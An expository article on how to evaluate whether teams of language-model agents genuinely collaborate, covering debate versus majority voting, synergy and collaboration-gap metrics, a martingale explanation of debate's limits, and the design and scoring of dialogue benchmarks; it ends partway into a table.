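# Evaluating whether language models can collaborate: theory of mind, disagreement and persuasion in dialogue between agents

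## What it means for language models to collaborate

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An agent is one running instance of such a model, with its own instructions, information and conversation history. Developers increasingly have several agents work on one task and exchange messages, hoping the group will do better than any member would alone. Testing whether the messages help is harder than it looks, because several agents can outperform one for reasons unrelated to what they wrote to each other.

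Suppose two agents receive a logic puzzle. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The agents must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Working separately, the first agent answers A and 7, which is correct, and the second answers A and 4. When they compare answers, the second writes, "I chose A and 4 because the rule is about vowels and even numbers." The first replies, "Good point, the rule does mention even numbers. Let's go with A and 4." The second agrees, and they submit the wrong answer.

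The first agent had been right. The 7 needs checking because a vowel behind it would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could break it. To keep the right answer, both agents had to notice that they disagreed and which card they disagreed about, give reasons for their choices, and weigh each other's reasons against their own before committing to one answer. The first agent never gave its reason, and the only step the two completed was committing to an answer.

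Computer scientists had described these steps well before language models existed. In *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* (1995), Chu-Carroll and Carberry described a program that plans together with a human user and must respond when the user's beliefs conflict with its own. A collaborative agent, in their view, compares the evidence on each side. It adopts the user's belief if the evidence for it is strong enough, and otherwise tries to justify its own, provided the conflict matters to the task. If the evidence is nearly even, it exchanges more information with the user before deciding. In their example, the program holds that Dr. Smith will teach an AI course next semester, and the user objects that Smith is going on sabbatical. The program accepts that people on sabbatical do not teach, but it has good evidence that Smith has postponed the sabbatical. It therefore keeps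 its belief, and its rules favour disputing the claim about the sabbatical over directly disputing the conclusion that Smith will not teach.

Chu-Carroll and Carberry distinguished collaboration from arguing to win and from labour negotiation. Someone arguing to win looks for weak points in the other side's beliefs, while a collaborator examines those beliefs to decide whether to revise its own. A collaborator also never holds back information for later use, as each side in a labour negotiation may. Chu-Carroll and Carberry could write these requirements into their program as explicit rules. The designer of a team of language models can usually only ask for such behaviour in a prompt, and must check afterwards whether it occurred.

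### The basic terms

A team is two or more agents that pursue the same outcome and deliver one result. Two copies of one model form a same-model pair, and two different models form a mixed pair. A dialogue turn is one message from one agent, which the others can read before writing their next message.

Grounding is how speakers make sure they mean the same thing by what they say. If one agent writes "the second card" and counts from the left while its partner counts from the right, they can agree and still turn over different cards. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent knows, believes or intends, and to act on it. In the puzzle, it would have let the first agent guess that its partner had simply matched the cards to the words in the rule, and address that mistake in its reply.

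Persuasion happens when one agent's reasons lead another to change its answer. Conformity happens when an agent changes its answer towards one that others gave, but would have kept its own if it had reconsidered the problem without seeing theirs. The card dialogue does not show which of these happened. The first agent wrote "good point", but it might have changed its answer just as readily after reading only "I chose A and 4", without any reasons.

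Researchers borrow two terms from organisational psychology to describe how well a whole team performs. A team shows weak synergy if it beats the average of its members, and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best member. Say four agents, each working alone, solve 50, 60, 60 and 90 problems out of 100, an average of 65. If they solve 75 as a team, they have weak synergy but not strong synergy, because the fourth agent would have solved more alone. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) adopted strong synergy as their criterion because it separates teams that use their best member's knowledge from teams that dilute it.

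### Workflows and votes are something else

Some systems called "multi-agent" involve hardly any conversation. In a fixed workflow, software passes one model's output to the next along a route the designer set in advance. Pappu and colleagues give the example of MetaGPT, which assigns its agents the roles of a software company, such as architect, coder and tester. In another design, Mixture-of-Agents, models merge the outputs of other models into a new one. Such systems can work very well, but the designer has already decided who does what and whose output goes where, so a good result may owe more to the designer's plan than to any ability of the agents to resolve a disagreement.

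Voting involves even less contact. In a majority vote, each agent answers independently and software counts the answers. This can raise accuracy without any communication. For example, if five agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. But the agents learn nothing from each other, and a lone agent with the right answer is outvoted, however good its reasons.

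In practice the categories mix. Pappu and colleagues let four agents talk freely for four rounds, with no assigned roles, then took the majority final answer as the team's. For testing purposes, this counts as collaboration because the agents can change each other's answers before the vote.

### Multi-agent debate and the doubts about it

Much of the interest in talk between models goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of one model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and is told to use them to update its own, and this repeats over several rounds. In one example, a word problem about a chest of gems, one copy first answered 225 and another gave the correct answer, 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560, which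 was also wrong, and only changed to 595 in the next round.

The method seemed easy to adopt because it needed no training and no access to a model's inner workings, only more calls to a publicly available model. Three copies of the ChatGPT of the time, debating for two rounds, answered 85% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 77% for a single copy. On sums with six two-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 67% to about 82%. Du and colleagues also tested a majority vote, which reached 81% on the school problems and 69% on the sums. Debate's four-point lead over the vote on school problems is about as large as the margin of error on either figure, so it is weak evidence that debate works better, but the lead of almost thirteen points on the sums is harder to attribute to chance. They also found cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached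 the right one, which a vote on the opening answers could not have done.

But copies of one model have learned from the same data and tend to share its biases. In *RECONCILE*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) therefore had three different models (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2) discuss each question. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a statement of its confidence, read those of the others, and revised its own, for up to three rounds. A vote weighted by confidence then decided the team's answer. The researchers defined convincing another agent as arguing for one's stance while staying receptive to the other's argument, which is close to what Chu-Carroll and Carberry had asked of their program. The mixed team beat the earlier debate method by 11.4% on a test of reasoning about dates. When the researchers analysed the method's components, they found that the largest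 gains came from the diversity of the models.

In the first debate experiments, Du and colleagues remarked that their agents were rather "agreeable", perhaps as a result of training on human feedback, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. If agents agree this easily, consensus is weak evidence that anyone's argument was good. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) later found in *Debate or Vote* that majority voting alone accounts for most of the gains researchers had credited to debate.

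### What human groups achieve by talking

The card puzzle is a version of the Wason selection task, which psychologists have used for decades because people do so badly on it. Moshman and Geil (1998) asked people to discuss it in small groups. According to the summary in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014), 70% to 80% of them solved it, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found a smaller but still large difference, with 50% correct in groups and 9% alone.

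If each person has a 15% chance of solving the puzzle alone, a group of five has about a 56% chance of including someone with the right answer, and a majority vote would almost always be wrong. To reach 70% through discussion, groups must adopt the right answer nearly every time, even when only one member has it, and some groups must also work out an answer that no member had at the start.

Whether discussion can lead a group to the right answer depends on the problem. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) used the term intellective for tasks whose answers can be shown to be correct by the rules of mathematics or of a shared language. Judgmental tasks, such as estimating a quantity by eye, are at the other end of the range. They allow no such proof, and people give more weight to whoever sounds confident. Even when a proof is possible, the person who is right needs the ability, motivation and time to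 show the others why, which someone who merely guessed correctly cannot do. When these conditions hold, groups tend to adopt the right answer even if only one member defends it, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

Trouche and colleagues tested whether arguments really produce this pattern, or whether people who are right just sound more confident. In one experiment, 42 students solved short problems with a tempting wrong answer, then read a printed argument by another participant, which carried no tone of voice or claim to authority. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one. Nobody switched in the 35 cases where a student had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

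In a further experiment, students tried to solve a puzzle about who is looking at whom, first alone and then in groups of three to five. Alone, 22% solved it; after discussion, 63% did. All 11 groups in the analysis that started with a correct member adopted that member's answer. The researchers excluded one other group that had a correct member but chose a different answer, because its reason was defensible (a widower, for instance, might count as neither married nor unmarried). In five of the 11 groups, one person persuaded companions who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had a wrong answer. Three more groups found the solution although no member had started with it.

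These results come from problems chosen because arguments should count most on them, so they are close to the best that people can do. Even when an answer can be proved, people can still follow a confident partner who is wrong. Trouche and colleagues cite work by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer when it was right, but so did 7 of 12 pairs when it was wrong.

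On suitable problems, human groups can exceed the minimum for strong synergy and outperform their best member. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports an experiment in which people had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. They proposed equations in letters, received the answers in letters, and tested their guesses. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs needed more attempts than the larger groups, which is a reason for caution about tests of language models that use only two agents.

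Laughlin (2011), in *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving*, concludes that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals, but the book concentrates on tasks with demonstrably correct solutions. Groups have a weaker record on other tasks. In the research that Pappu and colleagues review, human teams reliably match their expert when they know who the expert is, but usually achieve only weak synergy when they don't. A fair test of agents therefore has to specify what kind of answer the task has and what the team knows about its members.

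### Where a gain can come from

Talking takes time and computation, so it is only worthwhile if the agents have something to offer each other. Sometimes they have the same facts and reach different conclusions, as the two agents with the cards did. Even copies of one model can do this, because a model generates its words partly at random and can follow a different line of reasoning each time. Discussion can help when one agent is right and can show it, or when criticism of several wrong answers leads to a better one. If all the agents start with the same mistake, nothing in their answers will prompt them to look for it.

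In other teams, the members hold different facts. For example, one agent has read a customer's emails and another has the stock list, and neither can tell alone whether the order can go out on Friday. They may not disagree about anything, so they may not notice that information is missing. Each has to work out what the other lacks, share it, and ask for what it needs. Psychologists have designed an especially hard version of this task, called the hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone shares favor the wrong choice.

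The models in a team may also differ in skill, or each may do part of the work. If one model is stronger at chemistry and another at programming, the team gains when each recognises the other's strength and defers to it on that subject, and loses when they compromise between their answers. If two equally good agents each write half of a program, both halves can be faultless and still fail together, for example when one agent stores dates with the day first and the other reads them with the month first.

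## Choosing what the team must beat

Suppose agents A and B work separately on the same 100 problems. A solves 70 and B solves 60. Both solve 50 of the same problems, so only A solves 20, only B solves 10, and neither solves the remaining 20. They then discuss every problem and submit joint answers, 66 of which are correct. Whether the discussion helped depends on what the team's score is compared with. Researchers use at least seven comparisons, which run roughly from lenient to strict, though the order can vary by task.

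### Comparing the team with its members

The team scores 66, one point above its average member, which counts as weak synergy. If the agents never communicated and software tossed a coin whenever their answers differed, the pair would keep the 50 problems both had solved and, on average, win half of the 30 that only one had solved, for a score of 65. With two agents, the expected score from coin tosses always equals the members' average, so a team that only just beats that average has chosen between its members' answers barely better than chance.

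Many early papers on debate compared the team with a single agent. Unless the members are copies of one model, the result depends on which agent the researcher picks: the team scores 6 points higher than agent B but 4 points lower than agent A. A discussion also uses far more computation than one answer from one agent, so a gain may come from the extra computation. The stronger the single agent, the less room the team has to improve on it. *PACE* (2026) reviews several recent tests, including one in which Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations of tool-using agents on six benchmarks. In that test, the advantage of multi-agent systems shrank as the underlying model became more competent, and became a disadvantage once the single agent scored above roughly 45%.

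The best member, A, sets a harder standard. Pappu and colleagues express the shortfall as a share of the best member's score:

relative synergy gap = (best member − team) / best member

In this example, the gap is (70 − 66) / 70, or 5.7%. A team has strong synergy if its gap is zero or below. If the gap is positive, the team would have done better by giving every problem to its best member, here A. For tasks scored by errors, the gap is the team's error minus the best member's, divided by the best member's. The mixed teams that Pappu and colleagues tested on standard benchmarks had gaps of 6.3% to 41.1%.

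This comparison can be unfair to the team if the researcher picks the best member after seeing the scores. If five copies of a model that solves 60% of problems take a 100-problem test, their scores will vary by chance, and the highest score will typically be about 66. Choosing the best member on one set of problems and scoring it on another is safer.

Evaluators should also compare a mixed team with a team made only of copies of its best model. In *M3MAD-Bench*, a benchmark for debate methods, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three agents, each built on a different small model, debate questions from three text datasets. The mixed team averaged 72.9%. Among teams of three identical models, the worst scored 63.6% and the best 72.9%, so mixing models gained about nine points over the worst team and nothing over the best.

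### Giving both sides the same computation

A majority vote at equal compute tests whether the team gained from talking or only from producing more answers. With one model, researchers often call this self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most frequent. If three agents each give an opening answer and revise it three times, they produce twelve responses, so a vote among three answers uses much less compute. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a vote among the three opening answers on three small models. Debate came out ahead by 1.2 points on two of them and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 on the third. They describe the vote as matched in computation, but a vote among twelve answers might well have closed so small a gap.

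Reading also takes computation. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an agent in a debate must read every other agent's message before it replies. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with self-consistency at 980 settings, using the same total number of tokens for each. Self-consistency did at least as well at 93% of the settings, and debate did significantly better at 0.5%. The difference was largest when the token budget was small and almost vanished when it was large, where reading takes up a smaller share. Results from other tests are mixed. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate or other ways of combining answers did better at some equal budgets and self-consistency did better at others.

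Beating a vote doesn't show whether the agents improved because they read each other's messages or because they had a second look at the problem. The reflection control removes the second explanation by giving each agent its own previous answer and asking it to reconsider, as many times as in the debate, without messages from other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, call this isolated self-correction, and they added another control in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. If debate beats reflection but not the control with unrelated reasoning, the improvement may come from the longer prompt rather than from anything another agent wrote about the problem.

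Reflection can be a weak baseline because some models change right answers to wrong ones when they reconsider. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, lost accuracy when its agents reconsidered alone, so for that model debate looked better against reflection than against the vote. A careful test therefore compares debate with both reflection and the vote.

### Giving one agent all the information

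These comparisons assume that every agent sees the whole problem. If each holds only part of it, no member can solve it alone and a vote is pointless. The right opponent is then one agent that has everything, which gives the full-information solo score:

collaboration gap = full-information solo score − team score

Suppose one agent with both halves of a map finds the route 95% of the time, and two agents with half each find it 60% of the time. The difference, 35 points, is the collaboration gap. Dividing it by the solo score gives a relative loss of 37%, which can be compared across tasks of different difficulty. The term comes from *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), whose maze tests showed that capable models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction under another name. For a pair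 of different models, it uses the stronger model's solo score as the baseline.

Sun and colleagues require that neither half of the information be enough on its own, and that one agent with both halves solve the task at a high rate. If the solo agent often failed too, a poor team score might only mean that the problem was too hard. They also let the solo agent review its answer once, because agents in a dialogue can reconsider theirs with every message. Choosing easy tasks leaves little room to measure a benefit from teamwork. If the solo agent is right 98% of the time, the team can beat it by at most two percentage points.

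The ceiling is the share of problems on which at least one member was right when working alone. For A and B it is 80, and the team falls 14 short. To reach it, a team would have to recognise the right answer every time a member had it. Guessing can easily inflate the ceiling on multiple-choice tests, since at least one of ten agents guessing at random among four options will be right about 94% of the time. A team can also exceed the ceiling, as human groups do when they solve a puzzle that no member had solved alone.

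### How many problems a test needs

A score of 66 out of 100 has a standard error of about 4.7 points (the square root of 0.66 × 0.34 / 100). The 95% interval, about 57 to 75, includes the scores of both the average member and the best one, so we can't tell from this test whether the team has strong synergy, weak synergy or neither.

Part of this uncertainty comes from which problems happened to be in the test. Since A and the team faced the same ones, a paired comparison can remove that part by using only the problems on which their results differ. If the team failed on 12 problems that A solved and solved 8 that A missed, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 6.6 if one treats the two scores as unrelated. This is still larger than the difference itself. With the same pattern, the team's deficit would reach two standard errors at about 500 problems,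 and confirming its one-point lead over the average would take thousands.

### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues, who attributed most of the gains from debate to voting, also proposed a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one will give the right answer 60% of the time. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for each agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

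Write S for the sum of an agent's counts and p for its belief in the right answer, so that the count for the right answer is pS. The agent now reads n answers. If all agents are copies that see all the same messages, they hold the same belief, and on average np of the n answers will be right. The expected new belief is therefore

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p(S + n) / (S + n) = p

With counts of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, an agent in a team of five can expect to read three right answers and two wrong ones. Its belief in the right answer would then be 9/15, still 60%. The belief rises to 11/15, or 73%, if all five answers are right, and falls to 7/15, or 47%, if only one is. On average, it stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

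The theorem is about an individual agent's accuracy, but the team's score can change even when that accuracy doesn't. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time gain eight points by voting. If discussion leads them to agree on every answer while each is still right 60% of the time, voting gains them nothing. Batra and colleagues measured this loss by estimating the effective number of independent voters among three agents as 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right. After twelve rounds, the three were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters with debate and 1.70 to 2.10 with reflection. In the shorter runs, debate also ended in a unanimous wrong answer on 3.1 to 7.4% more of the questions than reflection did.

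The benchmark results of Choi and colleagues are consistent with this. Across seven datasets, a vote among five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9%, while the best of their debate set-ups reached 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. The vote also used fewer responses than the debates. On professional medicine questions, however, every debate set-up with Qwen beat the vote by one to two points.

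Choi and colleagues also found that whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how software extracts the answers. When they told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% on school mathematics and debate scored 88.7%. When they used the extraction method from the original debate experiments, voting fell to 67.0% and debate to 75.3%. That extraction method may account for some of debate's early advantage over voting.

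A direct test of the martingale model tracked the agents' mean accuracy over five rounds. Accuracy was mostly flat, but on formal logic the Qwen agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, so debate seems to have hurt them there. The series also leaves out the agents' initial answers, because round 1 in the paper's notation is the first revision. On arithmetic, Qwen agents averaged 81% when they answered alone and 54% in round 1. The martingale model doesn't predict this drop, although some of it may come from answers that the software could not read.

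### Whether agents give right reasons more weight

The proof assumes that every answer adds one to the count, whatever the reasons behind it. People do not behave like this. In the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, arguments often moved students from a wrong answer to the right one, but never from the right answer to a wrong one. If agents updated as these students did, their expected accuracy would rise as they talked.

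Choi and colleagues measured how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%, far above the plain vote, but enforcing this rule requires the answer key. They also tried two rules that need no key and favour the answer most agents gave in the previous round. Both improved debate, to an average of 76.3% after two rounds, but the plain vote scored 76.9%.

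Other theorists have changed the updating rule. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's private critique of what it has read, and belief drifts towards the right answer if that critique favours it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale with an earlier theory by Hu and colleagues, which assumes that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds weight for confidence, and expected accuracy rises if agents are more confident when they are right and listen more to confident colleagues. None of this contradicts the algebra. The disagreement is about whether real agents can tell good reasons from bad ones, which only experiments can settle.

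For small models without special training, the evidence mostly favours Choi and colleagues. Agents' reported confidence is a poor guide to which of them is right. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on difficult mathematics, Qwen agents reported an average confidence of 97.9% when 56.1% of them were right, and those with right answers were only 2.4 percentage points more confident than those with wrong ones. Incentives do not help much either. In an experiment in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), the prompt promised agents a payoff for each correct answer, but they abandoned right answers about as often as without the promise, and in many cases more often.

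The rates at which agents change their minds can mislead because they don't show how many agents were right to begin with. On difficult multiple-choice questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debating Qwen agents gave up a right answer 12.9% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18.9% of the time. Debate produced almost no net gain, because about 60 in 100 agents started out right. Roughly 8 of those 60 switched to a wrong answer, and roughly 8 of the other 40 switched to a right one. On mathematics, the same calculation gives about 4 losses and 8 corrections per 100 agents. That is a real gain, but agents that reconsidered alone also improved, and their team finished ahead of the debating team.

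Training may change this. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to teach agents to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to use other agents' reported confidence. They also started each debate from a more varied set of answers. Across six benchmarks, their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority vote. So the neutrality of debate seems to come from how untrained agents interpret each other's answers, and need not hold for all agents.

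### Debate against working alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna make the most direct comparison with the reflection control. They gave ten copies of one model three rounds, counting the opening answer as the first, and took the most common final answer as the team's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM-Hard, which has school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

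| Test | Model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

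Debate more than doubled Qwen's score in mathematics compared with a single answer, but self-correction did slightly better without any communication. Qwen did better still when its agents read about unrelated problems. Debate scored lower than self-correction in all six rows, although for Llama the differences were too small to be conclusive. Debate also used between two and three and a half times as many tokens, mostly for reading. The margins are less certain than they appear, because five of the six rows rest on 100 problems and the reported intervals treat three runs of each problem as separate problems.

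When debating teams failed, at least one agent had often started with the right answer. In 300 attempts at GSM-Hard problems, Ministral teams failed on 100 that self-correction solved, and solved only 17 that self-correction got wrong. In 96% of those 100 failures at least one agent was right in the opening round, and in 56% a majority was. The 96% figure overstates the problem, because it covers only attempts that the model solved with self-correction. Among all 238 attempts that ended in a wrong answer after debate, at least one agent was right at the start in 50.8%.

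Agents can also lose a right answer by running out of tokens, without being persuaded. When agents were limited to 350 tokens per turn on MMLU-Hard, Ministral's replies to other agents grew so long that 82.2% of its answers became invalid, so the researchers raised the limit for that test to 1,024. They kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard, where some of the agents that lost a right answer may have run out of tokens.

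All three models are small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and much weaker than the leading models of 2026. In a preliminary run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, even more agents adopted the most common answer (95.4%). But Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test models trained to reason at length, which may respond differently to other agents.

### More agents or more rounds

M3MAD-Bench reports better results for debate. Li and colleagues tested nine models on 13 datasets, with 500 questions from each. On text questions, ordinary debate among three agents beat self-consistency with five samples for four of the five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points on average. On questions with images, debate led by two to five points, but self-consistency was a weak baseline there. For four of the five models, it scored lower than a single agent asked for a direct answer. Debate still beat that single agent for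 four of the five. A method that instructs agents to oppose each other did much worse, scoring 38.2% on text questions with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 51.0% for one agent.

Additional rounds of debate did little to improve accuracy, which levelled off or fluctuated, and on competition mathematics fell slightly after the first few rounds. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions, which further rounds would be unlikely to fix. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer, but it was not selected as the final answer.

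Additional agents seemed to help more. As the team grew from two to six, Llama's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 53.4% to 56.6%, and a Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics with images rose from 66.6% to 70.2%. Both dipped at four agents, and with 500 questions each score has a standard error of about two points. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to an ensemble effect, in which a larger team is more likely to include an agent that reasons correctly. But a vote among independent answers also benefits from more answers. In the same study, five Llama agents that debated scored 57.0% on competition mathematics, and a vote among five independent answers scored 56.8%. On the image problems, five Qwen agents that debated scored 66.4%, and the vote scored 67.0%.

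## Running a dialogue that requires disagreement, persuasion and agreement

An evaluator needs a baseline to compare the conversation with, as well as rules for who speaks when, how the conversation ends, and which answer counts as the team's. Two evaluators with different rules can report different scores for the same messages.

*Collaborative Reasoner* (Ni, Desai and colleagues, 2025), or Coral, tests how well two agents solve problems through conversation. Both agents see the full problem and discuss it over several turns. To succeed, they must reject wrong solutions, persuade their partner of a right one, and agree on a single answer. The six tasks cover coding, mathematics, science questions and social reasoning.

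The models' performance collapsed even on problems that a model could solve alone, and Ni and colleagues blame undesirable social behaviour. In an earlier version of the study, from April 2025, they traced that behaviour to post-training, when developers teach a model how to respond to people. That version had only five tasks, which Meta's *Advancing AI systems through progress in perception, localization, and reasoning* (2025) lists as MATH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, ExploreToM and HiToM. None of them involves coding, so average scores from the two versions are not comparable.

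A team can score low because its agents defer to each other too easily and give up right answers, because they lose track of a long conversation, or because the software misreads their final answer. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator needs a record of what each agent believed before, during and after the conversation, as well as the score.

### Choosing problems and recording first answers

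The problems need answers that an evaluator can check and that the agents will sometimes disagree about. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses 1,800 logic puzzles, which can be made harder by adding characters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses expert-level multiple-choice questions that pairs of models answered separately, keeping the 620 cases in which the two disagreed and one was right.

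Keeping only disputed questions saves computation, but it makes discussion look more useful than it would be on the full test. Suppose exactly one of two agents is right on 30 questions out of 100. Choosing between their answers at random would get 15 of those 30 right on average. If discussion gets 20 right, the gain is about 17 percentage points on the disputed questions but 5 on the full test. The filter also hides any cases where discussion changes an answer that both agents had right at the start.

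Each agent should then answer privately, before it sees any message. Otherwise, an evaluator can't tell which agents changed their answers. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025), a study of how training affects group discussion, uses the same kind of card puzzle as the one in which the agents settled on A and 4. It gives a quarter of a point for each of four decisions: turning the vowel, turning the odd number, leaving the even number and leaving the consonant. It then subtracts the members' average first score from the group's final score. By this method, the agent that chose A and 7 started with 1 point and its partner with 0.5, an average of 0.75. Their joint answer earned 0.5, a drop of a quarter of a point that an evaluator who saw only the final answer would miss.

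### Talking, agreeing and running out of time

The instructions should tell the agents to find the right answer together and let them decide how. The evaluator still has to choose the speaking order. If the agents alternate, the first speaker may shape the rest of the discussion, so each problem is worth running twice, with a different agent starting each time. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), three agents looking for security flaws in software instead revise their views in parallel. This removes the advantage of going first, but two agents revising in parallel can each adopt the other's answer and disagree as much as before.

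Someone or something must also notice when the agents agree. With multiple-choice questions, software can compare letters. With free text it has to recognise that "one half" and "0.5" are the same answer, and evaluators often give this job to another model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MATRIX*, rebuilt Coral's workflow with one agent to extract answers and another to match them, alongside the two that talk, which they call the teacher and the student. (If the agents see labels like these, the student has a reason to defer that has nothing to do with the problem.)

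The extra model can mistake politeness for agreement. In *MA²P* (2026), a study of persuasion, the prompt for the model that judges whether persuasion has worked counts clear interest or a wish to learn more as success. That may suit a conversation about trying a new product, but an agent working on a mathematics problem can show clear interest in a solution it believes is wrong. A safer method is to have each agent enter its current answer in a separate field after every turn, and to declare agreement only when the fields match.

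Conversations also need a turn limit, which Jiang and colleagues set at five. A limit can reward giving in, depending on what happens if the agents fail to agree. Suppose an agent is 70% sure of its answer, its partner will not change its own, and one turn remains. If failure to agree counts as a wrong answer, holding out scores nothing, while giving in has a 30% chance of being right. An agent that knows the rule and wants the team to succeed should give in, although it thinks its partner is probably wrong. If a coin toss between the two answers decides instead, holding out has a 50% chance of success and is the better choice.

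### Scoring the conversation

The rule for failed agreement affects the score directly:

team score = share agreed and right + share not agreed × chance that the fallback rule picks the right answer

Jiang and colleagues use nearly the same sum in their theory. Suppose two agents discuss 100 disputed problems, agree on the right answer to 55 and the wrong answer to 25, and fail to agree on 20. They score 55% if failures count as wrong, about 65% if a coin flip decides between their answers, and about 69% if the evaluator excludes the failures. Any of these scoring rules can be reasonable, but an evaluator who chooses one after seeing the results can pick the most flattering.

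The fallback rule for teams that cannot agree can affect their scores. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One*, these teams return a verdict of "not vulnerable", so they score points on sound software without reaching a judgement and miss every flaw they fail to agree on. Wu and colleagues took a majority vote on each character in a puzzle and had GPT-5 break ties. GPT-5 is stronger than the models in their standard team, so some of the success in those cases may be due to GPT-5.

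Coral's main measure, agreement correctness, records whether the agents converge on the right solution. According to *Meta AI Introduces Collaborative Reasoner (Coral)* (2025), a news article about the April version, Coral also scores persuasiveness, the ability to influence the other agent, and assertiveness, the ability to maintain one's position, turn by turn. When Wang and colleagues ran 200,000 Coral conversations to test their software's reliability, agreement correctness was 48%. Without a score for a single agent working alone on the same problems, this figure can't show whether talking helped.

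An invented conversation shows how the scoring might work. A shop raises the price of a $50 coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. Agents A and B must say what the coat costs now. The right answer is $48.

| Turn | What happens | A's answer | B's answer | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Both answer privately | $48 | $50 | A right, B wrong |
| 1 | A states its answer and gives no reason | $48 | $50 | Nobody moves |
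| 2 | B objects that the rise and the cut cancel out | $48 | $50 | B assertive, but wrong |
| 3 | A calls this a good point, then asks what 20% of the raised price is | $48 | $50 | A assertive and right |
| 4 | B works out that the raised price is $60 and the cut is $12 | $48 | $48 | B moves from wrong to right; credit A with persuasion |
| 5 | A confirms $48 | $48 | $48 | Correct agreement |

B was wrong but as assertive as A, so assertiveness is worth rewarding only when the evaluator also knows which agent was right. A judge model could have misread "good point" in turn 3 as agreement on $50. If the limit had been three turns, the agents would not have agreed, and the fallback rule would have decided their score. The credit for persuasion in turn 4 is provisional, because B might have found its mistake by rechecking its own work.

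### When the majority starts out wrong

With three or more agents, an agent that has the right answer may have to hold to it against a majority. Wu and colleagues studied this with puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents must work out each character's role from the characters' statements. In one puzzle with four characters, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says that exactly one of those two is truthful. In the solution, Rachel and Violet are knights, so Olivia is a knave.

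The standard team had a strong agent (GPT-5 nano), a medium one (Qwen-Turbo) and a weak one (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each agent first independently assigned a role to every character. The agents then discussed the characters one at a time, and after each discussion could revise their views of that character. The table compares the percentage of puzzles solved before and after the debate, both by a vote on each character and by the average agent.

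| Characters | Vote before | Vote after | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
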